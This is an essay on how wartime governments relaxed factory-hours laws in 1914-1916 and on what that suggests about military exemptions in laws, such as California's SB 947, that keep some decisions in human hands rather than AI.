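# Wartime suspension of civilian rules and what it implies for limits on AI delegation

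## Wartime exemptions and limits on AI delegation: the background

A limit on artificial intelligence (AI) delegation is a rule that reserves certain decisions or work for people, or requires a person to oversee an AI system and be able to overrule it. Such rules often include a military exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or national-security activity. Labour law has a longer history of such exemptions. Governments limited working hours in peacetime, then relaxed the limits in both world wars, first for arms production and later for other industries, while telling private firms what to make. Many of these relaxations carried conditions, some were tightened before the fighting stopped, and several ended with the war.

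If states agreed to keep some work and some decisions in human hands but exempted the military, could a war extend that exemption to the whole economy? The history of wartime labour rules can't answer this, because limits on working hours and limits on AI protect different things. But it shows what governments did when they had a protective rule, a military reason to drop it, and an economy in which almost any industry could claim to serve the war.

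### What a limit on AI delegation looks like

California supplies three recent examples. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. The Act defines such a system broadly, as software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion, and that materially affects people. An employer who relies "primarily" on the system must direct a human to corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The National Law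 Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that legislators did not define "primarily", so it is unclear for now how much reliance meets that threshold.

The other two laws reserve some professional work for humans. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS in *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The second stops lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI, as ITPro reports in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

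SB 947 does not apply where a federal statute, regulation or binding contract requires an automated system, or makes one reasonably necessary, in developing products or services "for national security, military, space, or defense purposes". This exemption covers private suppliers as well as the armed forces, but only for the operations that the statute, regulation or contract covers. A shipyard that builds destroyers and ferries would still have a human-review duty for its ferry work. The same section also exempts the development of aircraft for the national airspace, military or not. Because a contract can trigger the exemption, it can expand as the federal government signs more contracts, without any amendment to the Act.

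Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 947, defended it by arguing that AI systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgments. Another argument for such limits would hold even for systems that made no errors.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need people. Firms make what people want because workers have wages to spend, and labour's share of United States output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments make concessions to taxpayers, officials and soldiers because they need them and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Voting and consumer choice add explicit control, but the paper gives at least as much weight to this dependence. If AI systems come to supply the labour, the dependence ends. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, and answer less to their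 citizens, give some idea of the result. The paper's term "gradual disempowerment" refers to the resulting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces human participation step by step. This can happen even if each system does what its user intends, because every firm or ministry that hands work over has a good local reason, such as competition with rival states. Kulveit and colleagues regard legal limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

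That is a hypothesis about the future, and nobody has observed an economy that stopped needing people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument along with a related scenario by Kasirzadeh, and points out that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. A major war might also interrupt that progress.

Still, the argument changes what a government would lose by lifting a limit in wartime. It loses little by dropping a limit that exists only to catch errors once the systems are accurate enough, but accuracy is no reason to drop a limit meant to keep people necessary. SB 947 fits the error-catching purpose much better, because it keeps a person in the decision to dismiss a worker but doesn't stop the employer from replacing that worker with software. The rules on medical judgment and legal work come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have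 in mind, since those rules reserve some of the work itself for people.

### Four ways to lift a rule in wartime

A suspension clause is a provision in a law or treaty that lets a government set its rules aside in war or emergency. The model is Article 14 of the International Labour Organisation's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*, which capped industrial work at eight hours a day and 48 a week, with listed exceptions. Any government may suspend the treaty "in the event of war or other emergency endangering the national safety". One act of government can suspend it for all the industries it covers, including mines, building sites, power stations and railways, not just arms factories. The *Hours of Work Commerce and Offices Convention 1930* repeats the clause almost word for word.

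The *Night Work of Young Persons (Industry) Convention, 1919* has a narrower exemption. It lets a government suspend the ban on night work in a serious emergency, but only for those aged 16 to 18, so younger children keep their protection. Because these conventions are treaties, suspending one frees a state only from its promise to other states. The state's own factory acts stay in force until it lifts those as well.

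A dispensation is permission for a named employer, or a class of employers, to depart from a rule, usually for a fixed time and on conditions. English monarchs granted dispensations on their own authority until the *Bill of Rights* of 1689 made void any dispensation from a statute unless the statute itself allows one. That leaves legislators to decide whether to include a power to dispense, as New York's did for wartime industry. Article 6 of the 1919 hours treaty allows similar exceptions in peacetime, for a temporary period, when an establishment faces exceptional pressure of work. Public authorities must first consult any organisations of employers and workers concerned, then fix a maximum of extra hours in each instance and set overtime pay at at least one and a quarter times the regular rate.

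An emergency decree can suspend a rule even if the rule has no clause allowing suspension. The decree rests on emergency powers, meaning authority that a government gains, or may use, only once someone has declared war or another emergency or found that one exists. Britain's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939*, which Parliament passed in a single day shortly before the war, enabled the government to make Defence Regulations "for suspending the operation of any enactment", including the factory acts. The regulations could empower other authorities or persons to make orders, so someone well below the cabinet might decide to release a particular industry from the rules. Parliament had given these suspensions blanket consent in advance, which distinguishes them from the royal suspensions of the seventeenth century.

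With non-enforcement, the rule remains law but officials stop applying it. The idea is at least as old as the *Bill of Rights*, which condemns suspending laws or "the Execution of Laws" by royal authority without Parliament's consent. Non-enforcement is harder to challenge or date when nobody openly orders it. If an inspectorate loses half its staff to the army, or quietly decides to leave shell factories alone, historians have to infer the release from falling counts of inspections and prosecutions. SB 947 leaves room for the same thing because California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors "may" enforce the Act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If those officials had other priorities in a crisis, the human reviewer could become a formality without any change in the law.

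A legislature can also amend or repeal a rule during a war in the ordinary way. The effect on the worker may be the same as under a suspension, but the old rule does not return after the war unless the legislature passes it again. SB 947 contains neither a suspension clause nor a power of dispensation, so a wartime release wider than its military exemption would have to come by decree, non-enforcement or amendment.

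Some limits on work are set by custom or agreement rather than by law. Dilution, the wartime use of less skilled workers in jobs reserved for skilled ones, weakened limits of this kind that unions had won from employers. It may be the closest historical parallel to delegating work to AI, since it concerned who could do a job rather than how long they could be made to work. SB 947 similarly allows a collective agreement to waive the Act, provided that the agreement does so explicitly, sets out pay and conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management.

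### Lifting rules and directing industry

Wartime governments tend to lift rules on employers while also directing industry, which means ordering private firms what to make, for whom and in what order. A shipbuilder might be allowed to work its employees longer hours but lose the choice of what to build. Because the two policies tend to arrive together, a tightly commanded economy is easily mistaken for a deregulated one, or the reverse. Sometimes one statute provides for both. The 1939 Act that let British ministers suspend any enactment also let them provide for the control of any property or undertaking. Defence Regulation 55, headed "General control of industry", added limits. In the form that Parliament kept in force through the *Emergency Laws (Repeal) Act 1959*, it let an authority prohibit or restrict, among other things, the re-export of goods and the construction of ships.

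By inference, emergency powers over AI could likewise loosen some rules and tighten others. A government might waive human review in weapons plants while forbidding firms to run certain models or reserving computing capacity for its own use. A state that took emergency powers therefore hasn't necessarily lifted any limit on delegation.

Direction and release can both depend on the official list of essential industries, the civilian industries that officials treat as necessary to the war effort or to national survival. Governments need such a list to decide who gets steel and labour first, and they can use the same list to decide who gets relief from labour law. A release "for essential industry only" is only as narrow as the list, and an industry left off it has a strong reason to lobby for a place.

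### Five questions and a test

Wartime releases differ so much that "the government suspended the factory acts" tells a reader very little. Five questions make the episodes comparable:

1. Who could grant the release? It might be a parliament, a minister, an inspector, or an employer and a union between them.
2. Who received it: arms makers, their suppliers, essential industries, or everyone?
3. Which rules did it lift, and which stayed in force?
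4. How long did it last, and did anyone have to renew it?
5. What was restored afterwards? The statute may return without the practice, for instance where employers no longer have the skilled workers whom the old rule assumed.

Scholars of emergency government use similar checklists. *Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions* summarises a typology by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino that covers, among other things, who may proclaim an emergency, who may exercise which powers, and who decides when normal order returns. In *Regulating European Emergency Powers*, Arribas (2024) structures a proposed European Union state of emergency around the conditions for declaring it, the allocation of powers, checks and balances, and departures from fundamental rights. Both schemes deal with constitutional design. A release from labour law also has a beneficiary, usually an employer, so this report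 lists the recipient as a separate item.

Exemptions can differ greatly within a single treaty. In the hours treaty of 1919, Article 14 allows a broader exemption than Article 6, with fewer conditions. Under Article 14, the government alone decides, and it can suspend every provision for all industrial employers. The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention restoring the rules. Under Article 6, public authorities must consult employers and workers, and can grant only temporary exceptions to establishments under exceptional pressure, raising the hours cap by a stated amount. Governments must also send the International Labour Office full information on their Article 6 regulations, but the treaty imposes no such duty for a suspension under Article 14.

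People can say "the exemption swallows the rule" about any exception they dislike, so the charge needs a definition under which it could be false. An exemption swallows its rule if it covers most of the civilian activity that the rule governed, or if it outlasts the emergency that justified it. If a wartime exemption covered only arms makers and their suppliers and ended with the war, the charge is false for that episode, however punishing the working hours were.

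The breadth of a release has to be judged by its actual use. Article 14 would permit a release across all of industry, but it releases no one unless a government invokes it. The best measure is the share of covered workers or decisions that the release reached. Where those figures are missing, the range of industries it reached is a rough substitute.

Duration is harder to judge, because governments can keep an emergency declaration in force for years after the danger has passed, and a release tied to the declaration would never count as outlasting the emergency. It is more sensible to measure the release against the war or crisis itself, with some allowance for winding down. A sunset clause, which ends a power or exemption on a set date unless someone renews it, helps limit how long a release lasts but not how broad it is.

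The surviving measure must also be a release from a civilian rule. Britain kept Regulation 55 in force in 1959, and the *Emergency Powers Act 1964* made permanent a set of 1939 defence regulations on the armed forces. Both are evidence that wartime powers can outlive their war by decades, but they don't show that factory workers failed to get their hours limits back. The ratchet effect is the weaker claim that crisis measures recede afterwards, but not to where they would otherwise have been. It could be true of a country whose exemptions passed this test.

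## How Britain and other states relaxed factory law, 1914–1916

When Britain went to war on 4 August 1914, its law limited factory hours in detail, but only for some workers. The Factory and Workshop Act 1901 set hours for women aged 18 and over, for "young persons" under 18, and for children, which mostly meant those under 14. The limits largely did not apply to adult men, and workshops that employed only men were exempt from the whole part of the Act on hours and holidays.

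William Bowstead's *The Law Relating to Factories and Workshops* (1901), a barrister's annotated edition of the Act, gives the limits on working hours. In a non-textile factory, women and young persons could work only within a twelve-hour span, such as six in the morning to six in the evening, with at least an hour and a half for meals. That allowed ten and a half hours of work on a weekday and, with a shorter Saturday, 60 hours a week. Textile mills had to allow two hours for meals and stop earlier on Saturdays, so their week was about 55 hours. The Act banned Sunday work for the protected groups, and the fixed span ruled out night work except for some boys. Children could work only in morning or afternoon sets or on alternate days. A few seasonal trades, such as bookbinding, could use some overtime in peacetime.

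Section 150 allowed the Home Secretary to exempt factories from the Act "in case of any public emergency". He could exempt a factory that belonged to the Crown, or any other factory for work it was doing under a Crown contract specified in his order. He set the scope and duration of each exemption. This was a power of dispensation rather than a suspension clause, because it could free a contractor for a particular contract but not the cotton industry as a whole. The power covered the entire Act, including the rules on fencing machinery, but the wartime orders dealt mainly with hours.

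The reference to contractors was new in 1901, and an exchange during the South African War may explain it. In February 1900, according to Hansard (1900), the record of parliamentary debates, Sir Charles Dilke asked what legal authority the Home Office had for telling inspectors not to enforce the hours rules at firms equipping the troops. The Home Secretary, Sir Matthew White Ridley, conceded that his emergency power applied, "strictly speaking, only to factories belonging to the Crown". He had relaxed the rules for contractors anyway because he didn't think he could justify delaying the army's equipment. The Act of 1901 supplied the missing power, though Parliament may not have had this exchange in mind.

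Dilke also asked to what extent these firms were filling private orders in normal hours and leaving government work for overtime. White Ridley replied that it "would be very difficult to find out". California's SB 947 could raise the same problem, because its exemption also depends on which work a contract covers.

### How an overtime order worked

Makers of army supplies began asking for longer hours, night work and Sunday work in the first days of the war. *Economic Effects of the World War upon Women and Children* (Andrews and Hobbs, 1921) gives the fullest account of what followed. The inspectors had expected requests from arms makers, but requests came from trades ranging "from big guns to boot nails, from blankets to tapes". Even while the exemption from factory law covered only Crown work, it reached a good deal of ordinary manufacturing, because an army buys most of what civilians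 buy.

An employer had to apply in advance, and each order covered only the firm that had asked for it. Officials considered the kind of work, how urgently the country needed it and how much labour was available. Labour supply mattered because the war had at first thrown women out of work, and in September 1914 over 40 per cent of them were unemployed or on short time. The inspectors wondered whether it was right for some women to work excessive hours while others had no work. But they also had to keep an army supplied while the Germans advanced on Paris, so they granted orders, often for far less overtime than employers had requested.

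A typical early order let the firm either run women's shifts of eight or twelve hours at any time of day or night, or add two hours of overtime on each of five days. A firm that chose overtime had to provide extra meal breaks. Officials rarely allowed overtime on Saturdays or any work on Sundays. Whichever option it chose, the firm had to post its working hours so that workers and inspectors could check them.

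The order ran for one month, after which the firm had to stop or apply again, but many did neither. In 1915 inspectors complained most often that employers had started overtime without authority and then carried on without renewing their orders.

As unemployment fell, the Home Office replaced these individually drafted permits with standard terms for each trade, based largely on joint conferences with employers and workers. A firm still had to apply before it could use the terms. Adelaide Anderson, the chief woman inspector of factories, thought the early orders "unquestionably necessary". She explains in *Women in the Factory* that late supplies and disrupted transport kept interrupting production, and firms needed to make up the time. The later British procedure looks more like the peacetime exceptions in Article 6 of the 1919 hours treaty than the wartime suspension in Article 14.

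### Permitted hours and hours worked

The Home Office issued 3,141 overtime permits of all kinds between 4 August 1914 and 19 February 1915. William Brace, its under-secretary, told the Commons that the orders numbered "many thousands" by July 1915 (Hansard, 1915). He added that in most cases the overtime for protected workers did not exceed 7½ hours a week.

These totals are a weaker measure of how widely the rules were relaxed than they seem. Because the early orders lasted a month, a single firm that worked overtime from August to February could account for six or seven of them. The totals also don't show what share of the women in British factories worked under an order. Some of the releases were certainly rare at first. Only 54 permits for night work were in force at the end of 1914, though the number rose considerably in the next three months.

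Andrews and Hobbs provide enough detail to set the law, the orders and the reported extremes side by side.

| Women's working week | Hours |
|---|---|
| Legal limit, textile factories | 55 |
| Legal limit, other factories | 60, plus limited overtime |
| First month-long orders, overtime option | 70 |
| Standard orders for a trade | About 65 in textiles, 65 to 70 elsewhere |
| General order of September 1915 for other non-textile factories | 67½ |
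| Special orders for munitions, 1915 | 70 to 80 |
| Longest weeks that officials admitted or MPs heard of | 95 to nearly 100 |

Brace's figure of 7½ extra hours matches the general order, which raised the working week from 60 hours to 67½, and I see no particular reason to doubt him about most orders. But the worst hours were in munitions, where the terms were loosest. In September 1915 Brace told the House that "in no case has permission been given to work excessive hours" (Hansard, 1915). That is hard to reconcile with orders allowing weeks of 70 to 80 hours, unless the Home Office considered such weeks reasonable for women in shell factories.

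The rules were relaxed for young workers too. Before the war, workers under 18 could work up to 60 hours a week, with no overtime. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment of Women and Juveniles in Great Britain During the War* (1917) summarises a wartime memorandum which found that their hours had often risen to 67 a week and that night work was common. According to Anderson, officials had at first allowed night work by girls under 16 and boys under 14.

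Some employers far exceeded the hours the Home Office had allowed. Officials of the Ministry of Munitions later admitted that many women worked nearly 100 hours a week for four to six months after the shell shortage came to light in spring 1915. The Commons heard of a factory where girls regularly worked ten and a half hours a day, seven days a week, and had "many times" reached 95 hours in a week.

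Part of the explanation is that a belief spread in September 1914 that the Factory Acts were in abeyance until the end of the war. In July 1915 the Home Secretary still had to put a notice in the newspapers explaining that the Acts remained in force, that an exemption needed an order, and that each order covered only specified matters. For nearly a year, then, some employers behaved as if the government had suspended the Acts for everyone. The government's readiness to grant exemptions must have made the rumour easy to believe.

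The inspectors also lacked information. They had long relied on workers' complaints, but Anderson recalls that in 1914 and 1915, when hours were longest, women worked willingly and complained only rarely and in extreme cases. Many had husbands or brothers at the front. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, had told munitions workers that they were serving their country just as soldiers were, and employers posted his appeal on factory walls. Resistance to very long hours came more from employers than from workers, as some employers had noticed that tired workers produced less.

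It is unclear how common the illegal hours were. The factory inspectors reported that, outside the Midlands, serious breaches in 1915 were striking exceptions, and that many firms didn't use all the overtime their orders allowed. Andrews and Hobbs think this is too optimistic for at least part of the year, and the admissions about 100-hour weeks support them. Anderson notes that women's hours, though long, rarely reached the extremes common among men in munitions. Men had no statutory limit even before the war, so the weakened rules may still have restrained employers of women, although the shortage of skilled male mechanics could also explain why men worked longest.

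### The Greenwood and Batley prosecution

Greenwood and Batley, an engineering firm in Leeds, made cartridges and other munitions. On a Friday in the first months of the war, or early in 1915, it kept women and young persons at work for thirty hours on end, until midday on Saturday. It brought them back on Sunday to work from six in the morning until five in the evening. Brace gave this account to the Commons on 10 June 1915 (Hansard, 1915).

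The Home Office prosecuted, but only after an inquiry and after consulting the War Office, which was the firm's customer or at least represented the army that needed the cartridges. The War Office agreed. Brace argued that such hours inflicted great hardship on the workers and harmed the war effort by making them less efficient.

The Leeds stipendiary, a salaried magistrate, dismissed the case. The Home Secretary then had it brought a second time. The magistrate dismissed it again, this time under the Probation Act, which allowed a court to let an offender off without punishment.

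Andrews and Hobbs describe a prosecution that is almost certainly this one, though they don't name the firm. In their account, the employer held an order allowing moderate overtime. One girl had worked thirty hours at a stretch, and another, who was under 18, had worked twenty-five and a half when she had an accident, which brought the case to the inspectors' attention. They report that the case was dismissed at the first hearing on grounds of national necessity. At the second, defence counsel called the prosecution "a piece of fatuous folly" and said that the Home Office ought to have struck a medal for the girls. "Now is not the time to talk about factory acts," he told the court. They say the employer was put on probation, which fits a dismissal under the Probation Act.

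Butcher, the member for York, defended the firm in Parliament. He said that the overtime had been trifling, that a machine had broken down in one department, and that every other department would have come to a standstill without the extra work. He wanted the Home Office to stop bringing such cases unless they raised a serious question. Brace replied that Butcher had been very seriously misinformed. When Butcher asked whether the magistrate had dismissed the summons, Brace confirmed that he had, but said "we cannot help it if the magistrates make a mistake."

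The breakdown story has some plausibility, since the rest of a cartridge works may well run out of parts if one department stops. But section 150 already allowed a firm to apply for an order in that situation, and Greenwood and Batley apparently had one and ignored it. The court gave the firm, after the fact and without conditions, a release that the Home Secretary had refused.

Peacetime judges had been much stricter. In 1898 a court held that the owners of a spinning mill must be convicted because a boy had oiled machinery during his meal break, even though he said he did it for his own amusement and against orders. In 1915 a thirty-hour shift at a cartridge factory brought no penalty, although the statute had barely changed on this point.

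Anderson says that successful prosecutions did much to check the worst excesses, so one magistrate's decision doesn't show that the courts had given up. But an MP claimed in July 1915 that "numbers of employers and magistrates" believed that protective legislation no longer applied, so the Leeds stipendiary may not have been the only one. The ministries responsible for shell production and factory safety had agreed that Greenwood and Batley went too far, but they still couldn't get the firm punished.

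### Controlled establishments

Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act in 1915, after the shell shortage. It gave the new Ministry of Munitions power to declare a factory a "controlled establishment". According to the UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915*, the Act restricted workers' freedom to leave their jobs through certificates and tribunals. It also made strikes in war industries illegal and sent labour disputes to compulsory arbitration, though strikes continued throughout the war. The same legislation relaxed union limits on who could do skilled work.

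Becoming a controlled establishment did not release a firm from the Factory Acts' limits on hours, because that still required a Home Office order. But both measures affected munitions workers, who for a time had less protection under the Acts and less freedom to quit. A woman who needed a certificate to change employers was in a poor position to refuse a fourteen-hour shift, whether or not the shift was legal.

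Control also gave a second authority an interest in hours. In June 1915 an MP asked whether Brace would take the Leeds facts to the new Minister of Munitions. Brace answered that it was "a matter for the Home Office, and we will look after it". By the end of the year, according to an American official's report that Andrews and Hobbs quote, employers were continually exceeding the permitted maximum, and the Home Office was finding it increasingly difficult to stop them without the ministry's support. The ministry had more influence over arms makers than a factory inspector did. In January 1916 an amending Act gave it power to fix women's hours on munitions work wherever the leaving certificates applied, so the law that had tied workers to their employers could now also be used to limit what employers demanded of them.

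### From Crown contracts to the national interest

For the first ten months, the exemption covered only Crown factories and Crown contracts. On 6 June 1915 the government widened it by an order under the Defence of the Realm Act, the main emergency statute of the war. The Home Secretary could now relax the rules in "any factory" if he was satisfied that an exemption was necessary to carry on work "required in the national interest". The reason could be that the factory had lost men, that workers had moved to government service, or that other wartime circumstances had caused difficulty.

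Under section 150, an official could check for a government contract, but the new order meant that a firm with no military customer could qualify because the army had taken its workers. By mid-1915 the army had taken workers from nearly every employer. Andrews and Hobbs report that investigators found the power "very difficult to handle properly", understandably, since almost any employer short of men could argue that the nation needed its product.

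The Home Office used the power widely. During 1915 it had orders covering some 27 trades affected by war demand, and in September it added a general order for all other non-textile factories in which exemptions were legal. Textile mills had their own orders, which allowed weeks of about 65 hours instead of 55. Clothing and boot factories had received early exemptions to equip the new armies.

The need for overtime in clothing, boots, shirts, leather equipment and surgical dressings had largely passed, at least temporarily, before the end of 1915. Across industry, employers made as many requests as before but asked for less latitude in each. But by 1917, orders let women work at night in flour mills, oil and cake mills and maltings, which extended the exemption to the production of food and animal feed.

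The Factory Acts did not cover farming, but local and national authorities also loosened the child labour and school attendance laws, and the published early exemptions were almost entirely for agriculture. Herbert Fisher, the president of the Board of Education, told the Commons in August 1917 that about 600,000 children under 14 had been "put prematurely to work" in three years. Two months later the Board of Trade gave a figure of 90,000 boys who had left school for work during the war. The two counts evidently measured different things, and neither gives a separate figure for munitions work, but they show that the relaxation extended to children far from any arms factory.

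By September 1915, little more than a year into the war, most of the industries covered by the civilian rule could be exempted from it. The limit on hours was relaxed less. The general order lengthened the legal week by an eighth but still imposed a ceiling. An employer who wanted 80 hours needed special permission, and one who took 95 was breaking the law. The charge that exemptions left little of the rule in force is therefore much stronger for the range of eligible industries than for the hours that officials authorised. Without a count of the women who actually worked the extra time, it's impossible to say more exactly how far the rule was relaxed.

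### Germany and France

Germany also relaxed its factory protections. The *Gewerbeordnungsnovelle vom 9. Dezember 1908*, an amendment to the national trade code, barred employers with at least ten workers from employing women or young people from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. and required them to give these workers eleven hours of unbroken rest. On 4 August 1914 Germany enacted a special law on exceptions to the employment restrictions of industrial workers, which J. Guttentag's *Kriegs-, Zivil- und Finanzgesetze* (1914) printed among the new war statutes. The law's title refers to industrial workers and doesn't mention arms production, so Germany seems to have begun with a broader category than Britain's Crown contracts, though the title doesn't show how many firms received exceptions. A separate law of the same day, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images (1914), let the Bundesrat, the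 chamber of state governments, order economic measures during the war. The Bundesrat had to report these measures to the Reichstag, the elected parliament, and repeal them if the Reichstag demanded it. Reichstag records show that a member named Albrecht and his colleagues moved a single-article bill to repeal the labour law, so at least some legislators did not want to wait for the exceptions to end with the war.

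France relied on instructions to its inspectors. According to a history published by the French Ministère du Travail, circulars telegraphed within days of the outbreak of war urged inspectors to show the widest tolerance so that production could rise. Inspectors could now authorise employers to exceed the ten-hour day, to put women and children on dangerous or unhealthy work, and to employ them at night. Most of the British orders did not go as far. They lengthened hours and rearranged shifts but did not generally send children into dangerous trades. A British inspector who found a thirty-hour shift could still prosecute because the Home Secretary had not allowed it, whereas a French inspector had been told to be tolerant and could also grant the permission himself.

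## Fatigue research, tighter rules and the settlement of 1919

Britain began to narrow its exemptions in 1916, mainly because officials had come to believe that very long hours were reducing shell output. The Home Office had made that argument when it prosecuted Greenwood and Batley, but had few measurements to support it. In a well-known trial in 1893, William Mather cut the working week at the Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48 and pronounced the change a success. Ministers introduced a shorter week in some state works, including Woolwich Arsenal, but most private employers found reasons to doubt Mather's findings, as John Pencavel recounts in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014).

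In mid-September 1915 the Minister of Munitions, with the Home Secretary's agreement, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, hours and other matters affecting workers' health and efficiency. The physician Sir George Newman chaired it, and the members included factory inspectors, medical researchers and the Labour politician J. R. Clynes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917) reprints several of its memoranda.

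The first, of November 1915, dealt with Sunday work. The committee thought that continuous work without a weekly rest, except for quite short periods, "is a profound mistake and does not pay". It added that competition often made it hard for one employer to cut hours alone, so the government might have to restrict all controlled establishments at once. In January 1916 it recommended an average limit of 65 to 67 hours a week for men, including overtime, and 60 for women, which was the old legal limit. It would let boys work as long as men, but wanted employers to try to keep those under 16 to 60 hours.

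Much of the committee's argument depended on the scarcity of labour. It observed that employers could overlook the causes of fatigue while labour was plentiful, but not when skilled workers were hard to find. It also listed harms that a manager might not blame on overtime. Tired people worked more slowly and less well even in their ordinary hours, and they took days off to recover. Foremen could not take days off, and the committee thought their exhaustion probably did more damage than the workers'.

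### Vernon's fuse turners

H. M. Vernon, who taught physiology at Oxford and had spent a vacation working in a Birmingham shell factory, collected the committee's main figures on output. He used records from large, new munition works where most people earned piece rates and no union rule restricted output. Because the figures came from wage sheets, the workers didn't know anyone was studying them.

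Vernon's fullest case concerned women who turned aluminium fuse bodies. They stood all day at capstan lathes, made seven cuts in each piece, and could not relax while the lathe was turning. Nearly 200 women did this work, and Vernon limited his sample to the 100 who had reached their full speed and had stayed on the job for at least 15 of the 24 weeks he studied.

In the six weeks before Christmas 1915 the factory scheduled about 75 hours a week, and the women worked 68.2. The factory cut the scheduled week in late January. Over eight weeks from late February the women worked 59.7 hours a week, and by Vernon's measure their hourly output averaged 23 per cent more than before Christmas. Their weekly output therefore rose by nearly 8 per cent, although they worked 12 per cent less time.

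The gain took some weeks to appear. In the first fortnight of shorter hours, weekly output fell to 6,591, about 3 per cent below the level before Christmas. A manager who judged the change by those two weeks' output would have gone back to the old hours.

Vernon checked two other explanations. If practice had made the women faster, the newer ones should have gained most, but women with five months' experience and women with about six weeks' had almost the same hourly output in both periods. The factory had also kept the same tools, machinery and alloy. He also had an earlier comparison from the summer of 1915, when 17 women worked between about 52 and 63 hours a week for five weeks while another 14 kept to the usual long hours. By the last three weeks the first group's hourly output was 18 per cent higher. When both groups went back to the same long hours, their output was identical.

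The 8 per cent gain in weekly output is less secure than the rise in hourly output. Vernon assumed that anyone who worked less than 45 hours in a week was ill, and he left those weeks out when he averaged the hours. Such short weeks rose from 4 per cent of the total before Christmas to 12 per cent in the spring, and complete absences rose from 2 to 5 per cent. With the omitted weeks included, his figures give an average of about 65 hours per woman before Christmas and 53 in the spring, and weekly output in the two periods differs by no more than 1 per cent. The factory still got nearly the same output from about a fifth fewer hours. Some of the extra absence may have been due to winter illness or the delayed effect of the autumn's hours.

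Vernon's other groups show how much the result depended on the job. The table compares the weeks before Christmas with the spring of 1916.

| Workers and task | Hours worked before | Hours worked after | Hourly output after (before = 100) | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women turning fuse bodies | 68.2 | 59.7 | 123 | +8% |
| 21 women milling screw threads | 67.4 | 59.3 | 109 | −4% |
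| 27 men sizing fuse bodies | 61.5 | 55.4 | 122 | +10% |
| 9 youths sizing base plugs | 68.3 | 57.0 | 142 | +19% |
| 17 youths boring top caps | 75.6 | 59.4 | 108 | −15% |

Sizing meant forcing each piece through a steel tap by hand, which strained one arm and shoulder all day. The youths who bored top caps minded semi-automatic machines. About four times a minute they spent less than two seconds swapping one cap for another, and otherwise they stood and waited. Rest could hardly make them faster, and Vernon concluded that this work would need 70 hours a week or more to reach maximum output.

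Those boys were between 15 and 18. The output argument gave good reason to shorten the week of someone doing heavy work at her own pace, but no reason to protect a boy whose machine set the pace. Vernon distinguished the hours that produced the most shells from the hours suitable for peacetime, which he thought were shorter in every case. He also warned that his figures covered only "the fittest who were strong enough to survive", since many people had tried munition work and dropped out.

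### Where shorter hours cost output

Ethel Osborne found a clearer case of lost output in the Industrial Fatigue Research Board's *The Output of Women Workers in Relation to Hours of Work* (1919). She studied women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, the heaviest operation in shell-making. A six-inch forging weighed about 140 pounds. Twelve-hour shifts were harming the women, so the factory moved them from two shifts to three, and the average time worked fell from 55.85 hours a week to 35.65. Their hourly output rose only 6.5 per cent, from 8.17 shells to 8.70, so each woman produced about a third fewer shells a week.

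This was mostly because the machine took five minutes to cut each shell, whatever the operator did. She controlled the pace only while fixing and removing the forging, and her time for that part fell by nearly a fifth, from 2.31 minutes a shell to 1.86. The women had been tired, and shorter hours made them quicker at the small part of the job they could speed up.

The shorter shifts had little effect on the factory's total output. Each machine was available for 118½ working hours a week instead of 122, and produced slightly more shells an hour. But keeping each machine running took three women instead of two. Whether such a change makes sense in a war depends on whether the country is shorter of machines or of people. The committee had recommended three eight-hour shifts for women where enough workers were available, but many towns lacked the workers, housing or trams.

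### Pencavel's reanalysis

Pencavel, an economist at Stanford, re-examined these wartime records almost a century later. He treats a person's effective labour as hours multiplied by effort per hour. If effort per hour falls as hours increase, effective labour grows more slowly than hours and may eventually shrink.

To see where that happened, he fitted a single curve to 122 weekly observations from four of Vernon's groups, allowing each group its own level of output. Output was proportional to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that the curve is a quadratic that starts at the same slope. Each extra hour added less than the one before, and weekly output peaked at about 63 hours. This shape implies that the fourteen hours from 49 to 63 added about as much as seven ordinary hours. Output in a 70-hour week was much the same as in a 56-hour week.

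For the same number of weekly hours, output was about 10 per cent lower when people worked on Sunday as well as the other six days. Pencavel estimated that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, so the extra 22 hours added no output.

The curve also helps explain Osborne's result. The factory she studied cut hours from about 56 to 36, mostly within the range where output falls in proportion to hours. Pencavel also analysed her data on 43 individual women, most of whom worked less than 49 hours a week, and found a roughly linear relationship between hours and output.

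Few observations lie beyond the peak, so it is safer to conclude that output hardly responded to hours above 60 than that the sixty-fourth hour reduced output. Hours were also not assigned at random. They changed with holidays, sickness, shortages of material and the army's demands, some of which could have affected output directly. People who fell ill dropped out of the figures, which probably makes long hours look less damaging than they were. Neither Vernon nor Pencavel can say how these workers' health fared over the following decades, or whether people would have kept up the same effort in peacetime.

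### The rules tighten

The timing suggests that Vernon's figures strengthened the case for shorter hours more than they started the change. On 5 July 1916, Christopher Addison, speaking for the Ministry of Munitions, told the Commons that the government had decided to bring women and young persons in controlled establishments back within 60 hours a week (Hansard, 1916). The decision covered boys like those who bored top caps. Vernon's report did not appear until August. He had been collecting data for months, so officials may have known his results earlier, but the committee had already recommended 60 hours in January, when by its own account it lacked detailed figures.

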